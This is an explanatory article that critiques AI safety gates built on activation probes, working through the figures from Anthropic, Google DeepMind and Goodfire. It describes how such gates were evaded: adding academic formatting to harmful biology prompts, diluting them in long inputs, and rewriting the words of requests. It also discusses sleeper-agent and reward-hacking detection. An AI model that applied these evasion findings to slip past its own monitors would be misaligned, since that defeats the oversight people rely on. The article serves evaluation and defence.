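# AI safety gates that rely on claims about a model's internal state: the critique and the evidence they need

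## What it means to gate on a model's internal state

A large language model is an AI system that has learned to continue text by training on a vast amount of it. Such models power chatbots like Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The companies that run these models place checks around them. One check may refuse a request for help with a cyberattack. Another may halt an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, and call in a human. A third may hold back a new model before it goes on sale. All of these are gates, meaning points at which a system blocks, escalates, allows or releases something because of a signal about the model.

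Many gates check only text, either the user's request or the model's answer. Developers now also use gates that rely on a signal from inside the model, or on evidence they take to reveal its internal state, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers (its chain of thought). People disagree about what claims such a signal supports. An alarm might mean that the model's internals contain something like harmful intent, or only that they contain a pattern that tends to accompany requests people have labelled harmful. People also disagree about how much this difference matters if the alarm is usually right.

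### From activations to an alarm

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates it using the earlier tokens as well. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. For one token at one layer, they form a vector, written h, often with thousands of entries, none of them labeled.

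An activation probe is a small classifier that engineers train on these vectors to predict a label such as "harmful request". Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the baseline: take a labelled dataset and fit a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics, to one layer's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the recipe in more detail. In its plainest form it runs like this:

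1. Collect example texts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run each text through the model and record h at a fixed layer, usually one near the middle. A text has many tokens and so many vectors; the simplest way to combine them is to average.
3. Fit a vector of weights w, one weight for each entry of h, and a constant b, so that the score w·h + b comes out high for the harmful examples and low for the others.
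4. Choose a threshold.
5. In use, compute the score for each new text. If it exceeds the threshold, act: refuse, say, or pass the text to a slower and costlier check.

Suppose a toy model's activations have only two entries, with h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5. Engineers usually convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which here gives 0.82. If the threshold is 0.7, the gate acts.

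The arithmetic takes very little compute compared with running the model, and the model has to compute h anyway in order to answer. This accounts for most of the commercial appeal. However, the fitting in step 3 uses no definition of "harmful". It finds whatever direction best separates two sets of vectors.

Probes began as a research tool. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached them to the layers of image-recognition networks to test whether each layer contained information about some factor, and suggested thinking of them as thermometers. Their results also gave an early reason not to read too much into a probe, which can do well even on a network that has learned nothing. When they put probes on an untrained network with random weights, the error in classifying a standard set of handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% as the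 digits passed through the layers. Language researchers then used probes to look for grammar and sentence structure inside their models, and safety teams later used them as alarms.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Suppose a probe scores fourteen requests, four harmful and ten harmless. The harmful requests score 0.92, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40. One harmless request scores 0.95, another scores 0.50 and the other eight score below 0.40. With the threshold at 0.70, the gate flags three of the four harmful requests, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the ten harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

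Research papers more often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The fourteen requests make 4 × 10 = 40 pairs of one bad and one harmless request. The probe ranks 35 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.875.

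That calculation doesn't use a threshold. If the operator must not stop any of the ten harmless requests, the threshold has to go above 0.95, and the detection rate drops to zero even though the AUROC is still 0.875.

Real probes with a high AUROC can still miss most bad cases when the threshold allows few false alarms. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an agent built on a small open model to predict whether it would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The test was small, and Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad runs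 at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%.

Operators care about this strict end of the scale because nearly all their traffic is harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a gate that catches every harmful request but has a 1% false-alarm rate still raises about a hundred false alarms for every true one. Repeated checks add to the problem. Gao considers a gate that checks an agent ten times during one harmless task, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is specified as per check or per task.

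Thresholds also become less reliable on new data. In the same agent experiment, thresholds that Gao had calibrated to keep false alarms within 10% produced false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20% on the test cases. The cause is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it is later applied to.

### Performance, internal and absence claims

Suppose a vendor advertises a probe that "detects malicious intent". To test it, the vendor's staff wrote 2,000 requests, half of them malicious, and the probe flagged 96% of the malicious requests and 1% of the rest. That result supports a performance claim, which states what share of bad cases a gate catches and at what false-alarm rate. A buyer can check this claim with fresh requests, without looking inside the model.

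The product page keeps the label but drops the numbers. A customer who reads it will probably suppose that the model represents what the user intends and that the probe detects this representation. That is an internal claim, meaning a claim that the gate's signal reflects a named state inside the model. It arose without anyone lying, because someone headed a spreadsheet column "malicious intent" and the heading ended up in the marketing. When the gate monitors an agent rather than a user's request, the inference goes even further, because the intent now seems to belong to the model.

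Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting models, published *Models know when they're reward hacking* in 2026. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating at a task. The title attributes knowledge to the models, but the line under it says only that the company found "a clear internal signal in models that accompanies reward hacking". A probe can establish that a signal accompanies reward hacking, but this alone does not show that the model knows it is cheating.

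*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method's first years, identified the main gap in evidence from probes. A probe shows that information about a property is available in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, makes the same distinction. It lists "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support, and calls for experiments that alter the activations and test whether behaviour changes.

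Gao adds an argument from information theory. A model computes its activations from its input text by fixed arithmetic. If Y is the outcome to predict, A is the activations and O is everything the model was given to read, then A adds no information about Y once O is known. That is, I(Y; A | O) = 0, where I is mutual information. A probe that beats a text classifier is therefore using information that is already in the text, but in a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw bytes contains more information than the picture, but only the picture helps someone who needs to escape the lion. A more convenient form is very useful in a gate, but it is not evidence of hidden intent.

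Research on deception probes uses the word "intent" for different things. The training examples in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tell a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then continue with the same words about the blue whale. Changing the kind of fact hardly affected performance, which the paper interprets as a sign that its probes detect intent rather than content. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) interprets its own probes more narrowly, as responding to a prompt that calls for deception whether or not the model then deceives anyone, but it accepts the term "intent monitoring" for this too. In data of this sort, the instruction to deceive and any intention to deceive always occur together, so a probe's score can't show which of them it detects.

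An absence claim is a claim that the model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective or an awareness that it is being tested. Probes provide weaker evidence for absence than for presence. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that a negative result shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the chosen point in the network. The property may be at another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. A positive result at least gives an investigator a case to examine, whereas a negative result looks the same whether the property is missing or the probe cannot detect it. Anyone who relies on a negative result therefore has to show that the probe would have detected the property if it were present.

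*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on research into human-like misbehaviour in AI, argues that in general the evidence should suit the kind of claim being made, rather than meet one high bar for every study. Claims about behaviour and claims about internal causes need different kinds of support, and problems arise when researchers draw conclusions about internal causes from evidence that supports only claims about behaviour.

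### The critique, and the smoke detector

Critics of these gates hold that companies are basing safety decisions on internal states they have not measured. A good test score shows that a probe can separate the two sets of examples in the test. The probe can do this using any difference between the sets, including vocabulary, phrasing, length or formatting, so the score does not establish that it detects the property it is named after. The score may not even predict how well the gate will perform next month, since that depends on which difference the probe uses.

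In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones and got over 98% accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. They then had a language model rewrite the malicious requests into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewrites correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. When the team rephrased the harmless versions in a different style, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases had done nearly as well as the probes on the original test.

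That is strong evidence about those probes but weaker evidence about commercial ones. The training data contrasted public lists of attacks with everyday instructions, which differ in many ways besides harm. A developer who knows this can add harmless look-alikes to the training set, as Kramár and colleagues did at Google DeepMind. The experiment shows that a probe can score 98% and still have learned the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that every probe has.

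The reply to the critique is that a smoke detector needs no theory of fire to be useful. It has to go off when there is a fire and stay quiet most of the rest of the time, and people can measure both. Barez and colleagues, for all their strictness about internal claims, accept this for safety filters. They cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to misbehave. The team built a detector from little more than the difference in activations between answering yes and no to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The team's explanation was that the triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. So the detector worked, and its working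 says little about whether it had found anything like a plan to misbehave. (Barez and colleagues, in the very passage that defends detection without mechanism, still describe the target as "encoded deceptive intent". The habit is hard to shake.)

A gate can also be useful even if it misses many of the cases it is meant to catch. The probes in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* caught about 43% of risky conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. A large language model doing the same job caught about 55%, but the probes used roughly a millionth of the compute. That makes them a sensible first filter in a cascade, where they screen every conversation and a more compute-intensive detector checks the ones they flag.

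The analogy is limited because fire produces smoke whatever the detector responds to, while people can change their prompts to get past a gate. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, describes classifiers trained to detect dangerous requests about biology. The classifiers had learned to treat the language of academic formatting, such as word limits and italic headings, as a sign that a request was harmless. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues took 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had scored as harmful and added requests for abstracts, keywords and journal quotations. The classifiers then scored almost all of them as harmless. The defender is right that a claim about a gate's performance can hold without a claim about the model's internal state. But when people are trying to get past a gate, it keeps performing well only until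 someone finds out what it responds to, so its owner has good reason to find out first.

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 put these claims to use:

- For the probes that screen requests to Claude and Gemini, the issue is a performance claim, that they catch dangerous requests at a false-alarm rate ordinary users will put up with.
- Goodfire's probes for open models on Baseten, a company that hosts models for other businesses, turn on the step from measured performance to an internal claim about what the models are doing.
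- Deception probes stand or fall by an internal claim, that the signal tracks deception and not the topic, the tone or the instructions.
- OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents rests on a performance claim about catching misbehaviour, which in turn leans on the internal claim that written reasoning reflects what an agent is really doing.
- Release decisions that assume a model does not know it is being tested depend on an absence claim.

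## Probes that screen harmful requests in Claude and Gemini

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a detailed design for screening requests to their commercial models with activation probes. Both wanted a safeguard cheaper than a second language model, which has to check every conversation for dangerous requests, including the harmless ones. When Anthropic used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to check prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cost of running Sonnet rose by about a quarter.

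### Anthropic's cheap monitors

That estimate comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues that tested how much of the checking could reuse computations the guarded model had already done. The team trained its detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts from a "constitution", a document that sets out what Claude may and may not help with, and the team varied the prompts' language and format.

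The simplest probe averaged activations over the whole prompt, and it did worse than the smallest language model in the comparison. Averaging drowns a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. The team's remedy was to score each token separately and keep a running average in which the newest token counts for half:

a_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × a_(t−1)

Here s_t is the score of token t, and the probe's final score is the highest value of the running average a. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which five consecutive ones score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain mean is 0.054, but the running average reaches 0.87 on the fifth of those tokens. With this change, the probe used almost no compute and roughly matched a separate language model that used 2% as much compute as the guarded one.

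The study also used the probe as a first stage before a stronger classifier. If the first stage uses c₁ compute per prompt, the second uses c₂, and a share f of harmless prompts reaches the second stage, the average compute is c₁ + f × c₂. For example, if the first stage uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, the second uses as much as the model itself, and f is 5%, the average is 5.1% of the model's compute. The best pairings used less than a tenth of the compute of the strong classifier alone, with little loss of performance.

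Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured performance only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. They acknowledged that their attack prompts came from people who had been trying to beat other classifiers, and that nobody had yet attacked the probes directly. They also warned that a cascade might make an attacker's job easier, since the strong second stage never checks anything the weak first stage lets through.

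### Constitutional Classifiers++

The production version followed in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out to replace a system that checked prompts with one language model and answers with another. Testers had found ways past it, and the team's first change was to use a single "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to beat but cost 50% more. The team then split the work between a small language model and a larger one, and finally put a probe in front. The finished system, which the team built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, works like this:

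1. While Claude writes its answer, a linear probe computes a score at every token from Claude's activations.
2. If the smoothed score stays below a threshold, the answer goes out as normal. About 94.5% of traffic gets no further check.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained as a classifier.
4. The system adds the two raw scores, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

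The probe differs from the plain recipe in three ways. It takes activations from every layer at once, joined into one long vector. Its training smooths scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger an alarm alone. The third change is needed because each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is over. If two conversations open with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe's score on that paragraph towards 50%.

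To avoid this, the team weighted each token's error by the exponential of its smoothed score, so a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. A low score on the innocent opening of a harmful conversation therefore adds almost nothing to the total error, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation adds a great deal.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by testers whose work was not used in training. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the all-layer probe. That nearly matched the Haiku classifier, although the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers, so step 4 combines the two.

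Outside red-teamers tried to break each design for bounties of up to $35,000. They had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "serious breach" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Compute, relative to the old system | Serious breaches | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
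|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus language model | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is the best supported of these results. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the two-model cascade. Anthropic's announcement, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

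The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, which is much better evidence than a test set. Anthropic describes it as the rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, and don't report checking which of the refused queries were harmless. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05% even if every refusal was a mistake. The figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through.

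The announcement also claims an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its first-generation system. When the team ran its own version of that system for comparison, the rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. And adding the probe seems to have raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%. (The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* in the records of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, presents the cascade without a probe as the production system and the probes as an exploration.)

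One serious breach in 1,736 hours of paid attacks is a good result for robustness, and no tester got all eight answers at the required level of detail. The ranking of the systems is much less certain. If breaches turned up at random at the two-model cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce one or none about 48% of the time. At the oldest system's rate, the chance would still be about 12%. The team also changed the bounties and half of the questions between campaigns. The results therefore support the claim that the system using less compute is hard to break, but they can't show that it is harder to break than the one it replaced. No one got all eight answers from the two-model cascade in its paid campaign either, but expert testers outside the bounty programme did defeat it.

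These are all performance claims, and the paper mostly keeps to them. The announcement goes further. It says that when Claude processes a dubious request, its activations reflect something like "this seems harmful", and it compares the probe's signal to Claude's "gut intuitions". It also says that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate internal representations. The paper doesn't test what the probe's signal represents, and the live attacks tested the probe and the classifier together, so they can't show how hard the probe alone is to fool. A post on a United Nations University site goes further still and refers to understanding intent in its title, *From 'Catching Bad Words' to 'Understanding Bad Intent'*.

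### The Gemini probes and a million tokens of code

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. In their data, "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" counts as an attack, while a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 counts as harmless. Security experts labelled both kinds of request. The probes score only the user's input, not Gemini's response.

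Long inputs caused the worst failures. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a user can paste in several codebases along with a question. To imitate this, the team surrounded short requests with public code, which brought the harmless prompts to an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged over all tokens caught 86% of the short attacks but only 1% of the long ones.

A more elaborate "attention probe" didn't fix this, missing 88% of the long attacks. It learns to score each token's importance, then takes an average in which each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose ten tokens contain the dangerous request and each scores 8 points above the rest, which gives it about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those ten tokens have 97% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but about 3% in a 900,000-token prompt, because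 there are so many more ordinary tokens.

Training on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The team preferred to change how the probe combines tokens. Its MultiMax design uses the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scoring rules, so extra harmless text can't dilute the signal. A second design takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. AlphaEvolve arrived at a similar design to MultiMax on its own.

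Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, since more text means more chances for a stray high score. One MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but wrongly flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. The window-based probe, which the team selected for its further experiments, was a compromise. In the table, "Flash" is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to act as a classifier.

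| Test set | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Window probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Short everyday prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
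| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The window probe learned only from short prompts, so 3% is impressive. Conversations that become malicious over several turns remained hard to classify, perhaps because the training set contained only 41 of them. Every classifier in the comparison missed some prompts designed to get past safeguards, and the window probe missed 42% of one set.

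The weighted error in the last row combines all the test sets, including those adversarial prompts, and counts a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is defensible for a product with very many harmless users, but it also means the averaging probe can miss practically every long attack and still have an overall error of 6.2%. A reader who sees only that figure would not notice the failure on long attacks.

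The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested came close to Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and beat the smaller Flash-Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also writes that one probe outperformed every language model they tested, but their results table contradicts this. The best probe, which was trained on long prompts, scored 2.38%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where lower is better. The gain over older probes may also look larger than it is. In a side experiment on public data, the team's plain linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with a standard logistic regression. The team attributed the gap to training settings that it had tuned for bigger probes.

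The Gemini paper also recommends a cascade. Anthropic's system sends everything suspicious to the second stage, while the Gemini design accepts the probe's result when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error, though the error bars overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

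### The case that probes learn surface patterns

Google's results on long prompts show a probe failing when the format changes. A few months earlier, Wang and colleagues had argued that probes for malicious requests have a more basic problem. If a probe has found a stable representation of harmfulness in a model's activations, it should work on harmful requests from any source. They hypothesised that probes instead learn surface patterns, namely how people phrase instructions and whether trigger words are present.

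The team first tested probes on unfamiliar data. It built them for seven open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, using at most 500 malicious and 500 ordinary prompts for each probe. The probes were nearly perfect on familiar data, but they detected only 0% to 43% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two other public datasets that contain only malicious requests. One probe on the largest Gemma model scored 99.4% on familiar data but caught none of the HarmBench requests. The probes also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the instructions in an unfamiliar harmless set.

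The word-swapping experiment tested the effect of phrasing, and the probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites of malicious prompts. To test the effect of trigger words, the team used XSTest, a collection of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Switching to another type of classifier or another layer made little difference. Even at the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing, probes scored 94% to 98% on familiar data, so very shallow cues were enough to separate the training sets.

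Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether the HarmBench and AdvBench requests that the probes missed were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The probes had therefore not picked up whatever those models compute to answer the question.

Two features of the experiments might make the results look worse than they would be for a working gate. First, the team's rewriting instructions asked for harmless words that resembled the originals in sound or form, such as changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Few real users type that, so the false-alarm rate on such sentences doesn't predict the rate on ordinary traffic. Second, accuracy depends on a threshold. If all the scores shift downwards on a new dataset, accuracy can fall to 0% while the ranking stays intact, and a new threshold would fix that. Accuracy alone can't show whether the scores shifted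 in this way or the ranking itself failed.

Other evidence suggests that the ranking suffers, but much less than a fall to 0% implies. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a later paper on malicious-request probes, cites an experiment by Fomin, who left whole datasets out of training and found that AUROC dropped by 8 to 16 points. Fomin also found that dataset-specific shortcuts in the models' internal features did not account for the drop. Two sets of results now support the loss on new data, but it is still unclear whether Wang and colleagues explained it correctly.

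### How far the criticism reaches

Anthropic and Google trained their probes on data that removes some of the easiest shortcuts. Anthropic's earlier study varied the language and format of harmful and harmless prompts alike, which makes format a poor clue to the label. Google included harmless security questions in training, and its window probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of new ones, whereas the probes of Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest. The two tests differ, but even Google's crude averaging probe wrongly flagged only 11.4%, so the low rates are probably due more to the training data than to the probe's design.

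Better data doesn't guarantee that the shortcuts are gone, because a developer can balance the data only for cues it has thought of. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found biology classifiers that treated academic formatting as a sign that a request was harmless. Google's long-prompt result also confirms the more practical half of the criticism, that a probe's score on familiar data may be worthless for predicting its performance on unfamiliar data, even when the probe was trained on carefully labelled examples.

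The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms, but not its failures to flag harmful requests. Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic and the full system refuses 0.05%, so roughly 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges are judged acceptable. A false alarm on a phrase like "kill a Python process" therefore uses some extra compute but usually doesn't lead to a refusal. However, the probe has 55% of the weight in the final score, so a surface cue can still tip a close decision. Google's cascade is more exposed to false alarms because it flags exchanges with very high probe scores without a second check.

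Missed attacks are the serious problem, because neither cascade sends a request with a low probe score to the second stage. The datasets on which Wang and colleagues' probes caught almost nothing are therefore a better warning to operators than the harmless rewrites. Anthropic answers that people paid to find requests the whole system would miss found very few. That is direct evidence of how well the gate performs, whichever cues the probe uses, at least against the kinds of attack the testers tried. It doesn't support the claim that Claude's activations reflect the thought "this seems harmful". Wang and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that claim, and Anthropic has published nothing that would settle it.

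### What the developers left unpublished

Publishing thresholds and training prompts would help attackers, which explains some of the gaps. Publishing other missing details would help outsiders judge the claims, with little risk to security.

Anthropic's publications leave out:

- the size of the training set for the production probe, and the thresholds at both stages
- how often the probe flagged harmless science questions, which the paper describes only as more often than the external classifiers
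- any breakdown of the refused traffic into dangerous and harmless requests, or any estimate of the dangerous requests missed
- the probe's results under live attack without the second stage
- the true costs in the 2025 study, which Anthropic withheld for commercial reasons and replaced with illustrative ones.

Google DeepMind's paper says that its findings "informed" the deployment of probes in Gemini products, which leaves the deployed system itself largely undescribed. It does not give:

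- which design Google deployed, in which products, and with what thresholds
- what happens to a user whose request the gate flags
- the refusal or escalation rate on live traffic, where Anthropic at least published a month of data
- a count of the harmless security questions in the training set, although it gives a total of 3,175 examples.

Neither company reports running the word-swapping test on a production probe. The test would need only the attack prompts they already have and a language model to rewrite them.

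## Goodfire's probes for open models on Baseten

Anthropic and Google built their probes for models that they train, host and update themselves. In October 2026 Goodfire released probes for other companies' open-weight models that run on Baseten's servers. Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model. The published results concern "bad sessions", where a session is a whole conversation or agent task rather than a single request.

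### Monitoring someone else's model

Those results are for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, dates the model's release to July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. The two bodies found that it performed well below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks.

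Kimi K3's weights are open, so an attacker with the hardware can download the model and run it without a probe. A gate at Baseten can protect a business from its own users and from its own agents' mistakes, but it can't keep the model's abilities from that attacker. Anthropic can at least try to do so with its gate, because Claude runs only where Anthropic allows it to.

A probe also needs the model's activations, and a business that uses a model over the internet normally gets back only text. The host therefore has to collect the activations or let someone else do so, which is harder than the arithmetic of a probe suggests. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model and lists what makes models in commercial use difficult to work with. They are very large, they reason over many steps and call outside tools,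 and many have "mixture-of-experts" layers, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks.

Goodfire had already put probes into a customer's product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, for the AI agents of the Japanese internet company Rakuten. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a list f in which nearly every entry is zero. In a common form,

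f = max(0, E·h + c), and h ≈ D·f + d

where training chooses the matrices E and D and the constants c and d so that f reconstructs h as closely as possible with few active entries. The hope is that each entry then corresponds to something a person can recognise. The probe classifies f instead of h.

Goodfire and Rakuten found that these probes carried over from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did. They performed about as well as language models asked to do the same job, at far lower cost. This is a good test, because the probes of Wang and colleagues failed when the dataset changed. The results are also easier to check, because a reader can see whether a message contains a phone number without having to decide what the model was thinking. Deciding whether a session was bad takes much more judgement.

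### Two results for Kimi K3

Press reports of the Baseten launch give two sets of results for the probes. In one, the probes caught 94% of bad sessions and raised false alarms on 8.7% of harmless ones. In the other, they caught 93% and raised false alarms on 5.5%.

Both pairs of figures could describe one probe at two thresholds, since the detection and false-alarm rates are both lower in the second pair. They could also come from two versions of the probe or two sets of test sessions, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. The gap in detection may be due to chance, since one percentage point is two sessions in a test with 200 bad ones. The gap in false alarms is harder to attribute to chance, since it would be 32 sessions in a test with 1,000 harmless ones.

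If it is one probe at two thresholds, the looser one makes sense only for an operator who is very worried about missing a single bad session. In 100,000 sessions of which 100 are bad, the stricter setting flags 93 bad sessions and about 5,495 harmless ones, so a reviewer reads about 60 sessions for each bad one found. The looser setting flags one more bad session and about 3,200 more harmless ones. The published percentages are rounded, so the number of extra reviews needed to find one more bad session could be half that or much higher.

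The evidence for a probe depends on how someone decided which sessions were bad. Testers can write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and count every resulting session as bad, but then the probe may only be detecting provocative prompts. Experts can read and label the transcripts, which is slow. A language model can label them faster, but the probe is then judged against labels that include the language model's mistakes.

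Suppose a test has 1,000 sessions, 100 of them bad. A language model labels them, correctly marking 95 of the bad sessions but also marking 5% of the 900 harmless ones, which is 45 sessions. Nearly a third of the 140 sessions labelled bad are therefore harmless. A probe that was always right would flag only 95 of those 140, so its published detection rate would be 68%. A probe could score 94% against these labels only by reproducing the labeller's errors. A published rate of 94% could therefore mean that a probe detects bad behaviour very well or that it closely imitates another classifier, and a buyer can only tell which by having people read a sample of the sessions.

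Measuring false alarms per session is sensible in one respect, because the rate already includes the repeated checks that Gao warned about, but only for sessions as long as those in the test. If any one alarm flags the session and false alarms are independent, as in Gao's example, a harmless session ten times as long would have about a 60% chance of being flagged instead of 8.7%. A customer whose coding agents work for hours should expect a higher false-alarm rate per session than one that runs short support chats, unless the probe's design or threshold accounts for length.

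### One correct flag in 93, or in 60

Detection rates and false-alarm rates describe how the probe treats sessions whose status is known. An operator looking at a flag has the opposite problem and wants to know how likely it is that the flagged session is bad. That also depends on how common bad sessions are. If π is the share of sessions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

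share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one session in 1,000 is bad, the looser Kimi K3 result implies 94 correct flags and about 8,691 false ones per 100,000 sessions, so about one flag in 93 is correct. Under the stricter result, about one flag in 60 is correct.

It is easier to see what the probe contributes by working in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a session is bad by d/f, which is about 11 for the first result and 17 for the second. That is real information. It looks feeble only because the odds start at 1 to 999, and the picture changes a lot when bad sessions are more common:

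| Share of sessions that are bad | Correct flags at 94% and 8.7% | Correct flags at 93% and 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.17% |

So the same probe might suit one customer but not another. An agent that often cheats on its coding tests could plausibly belong in the top row. At an ordinary business, requests for help with a serious crime probably belong in the bottom row or below it.

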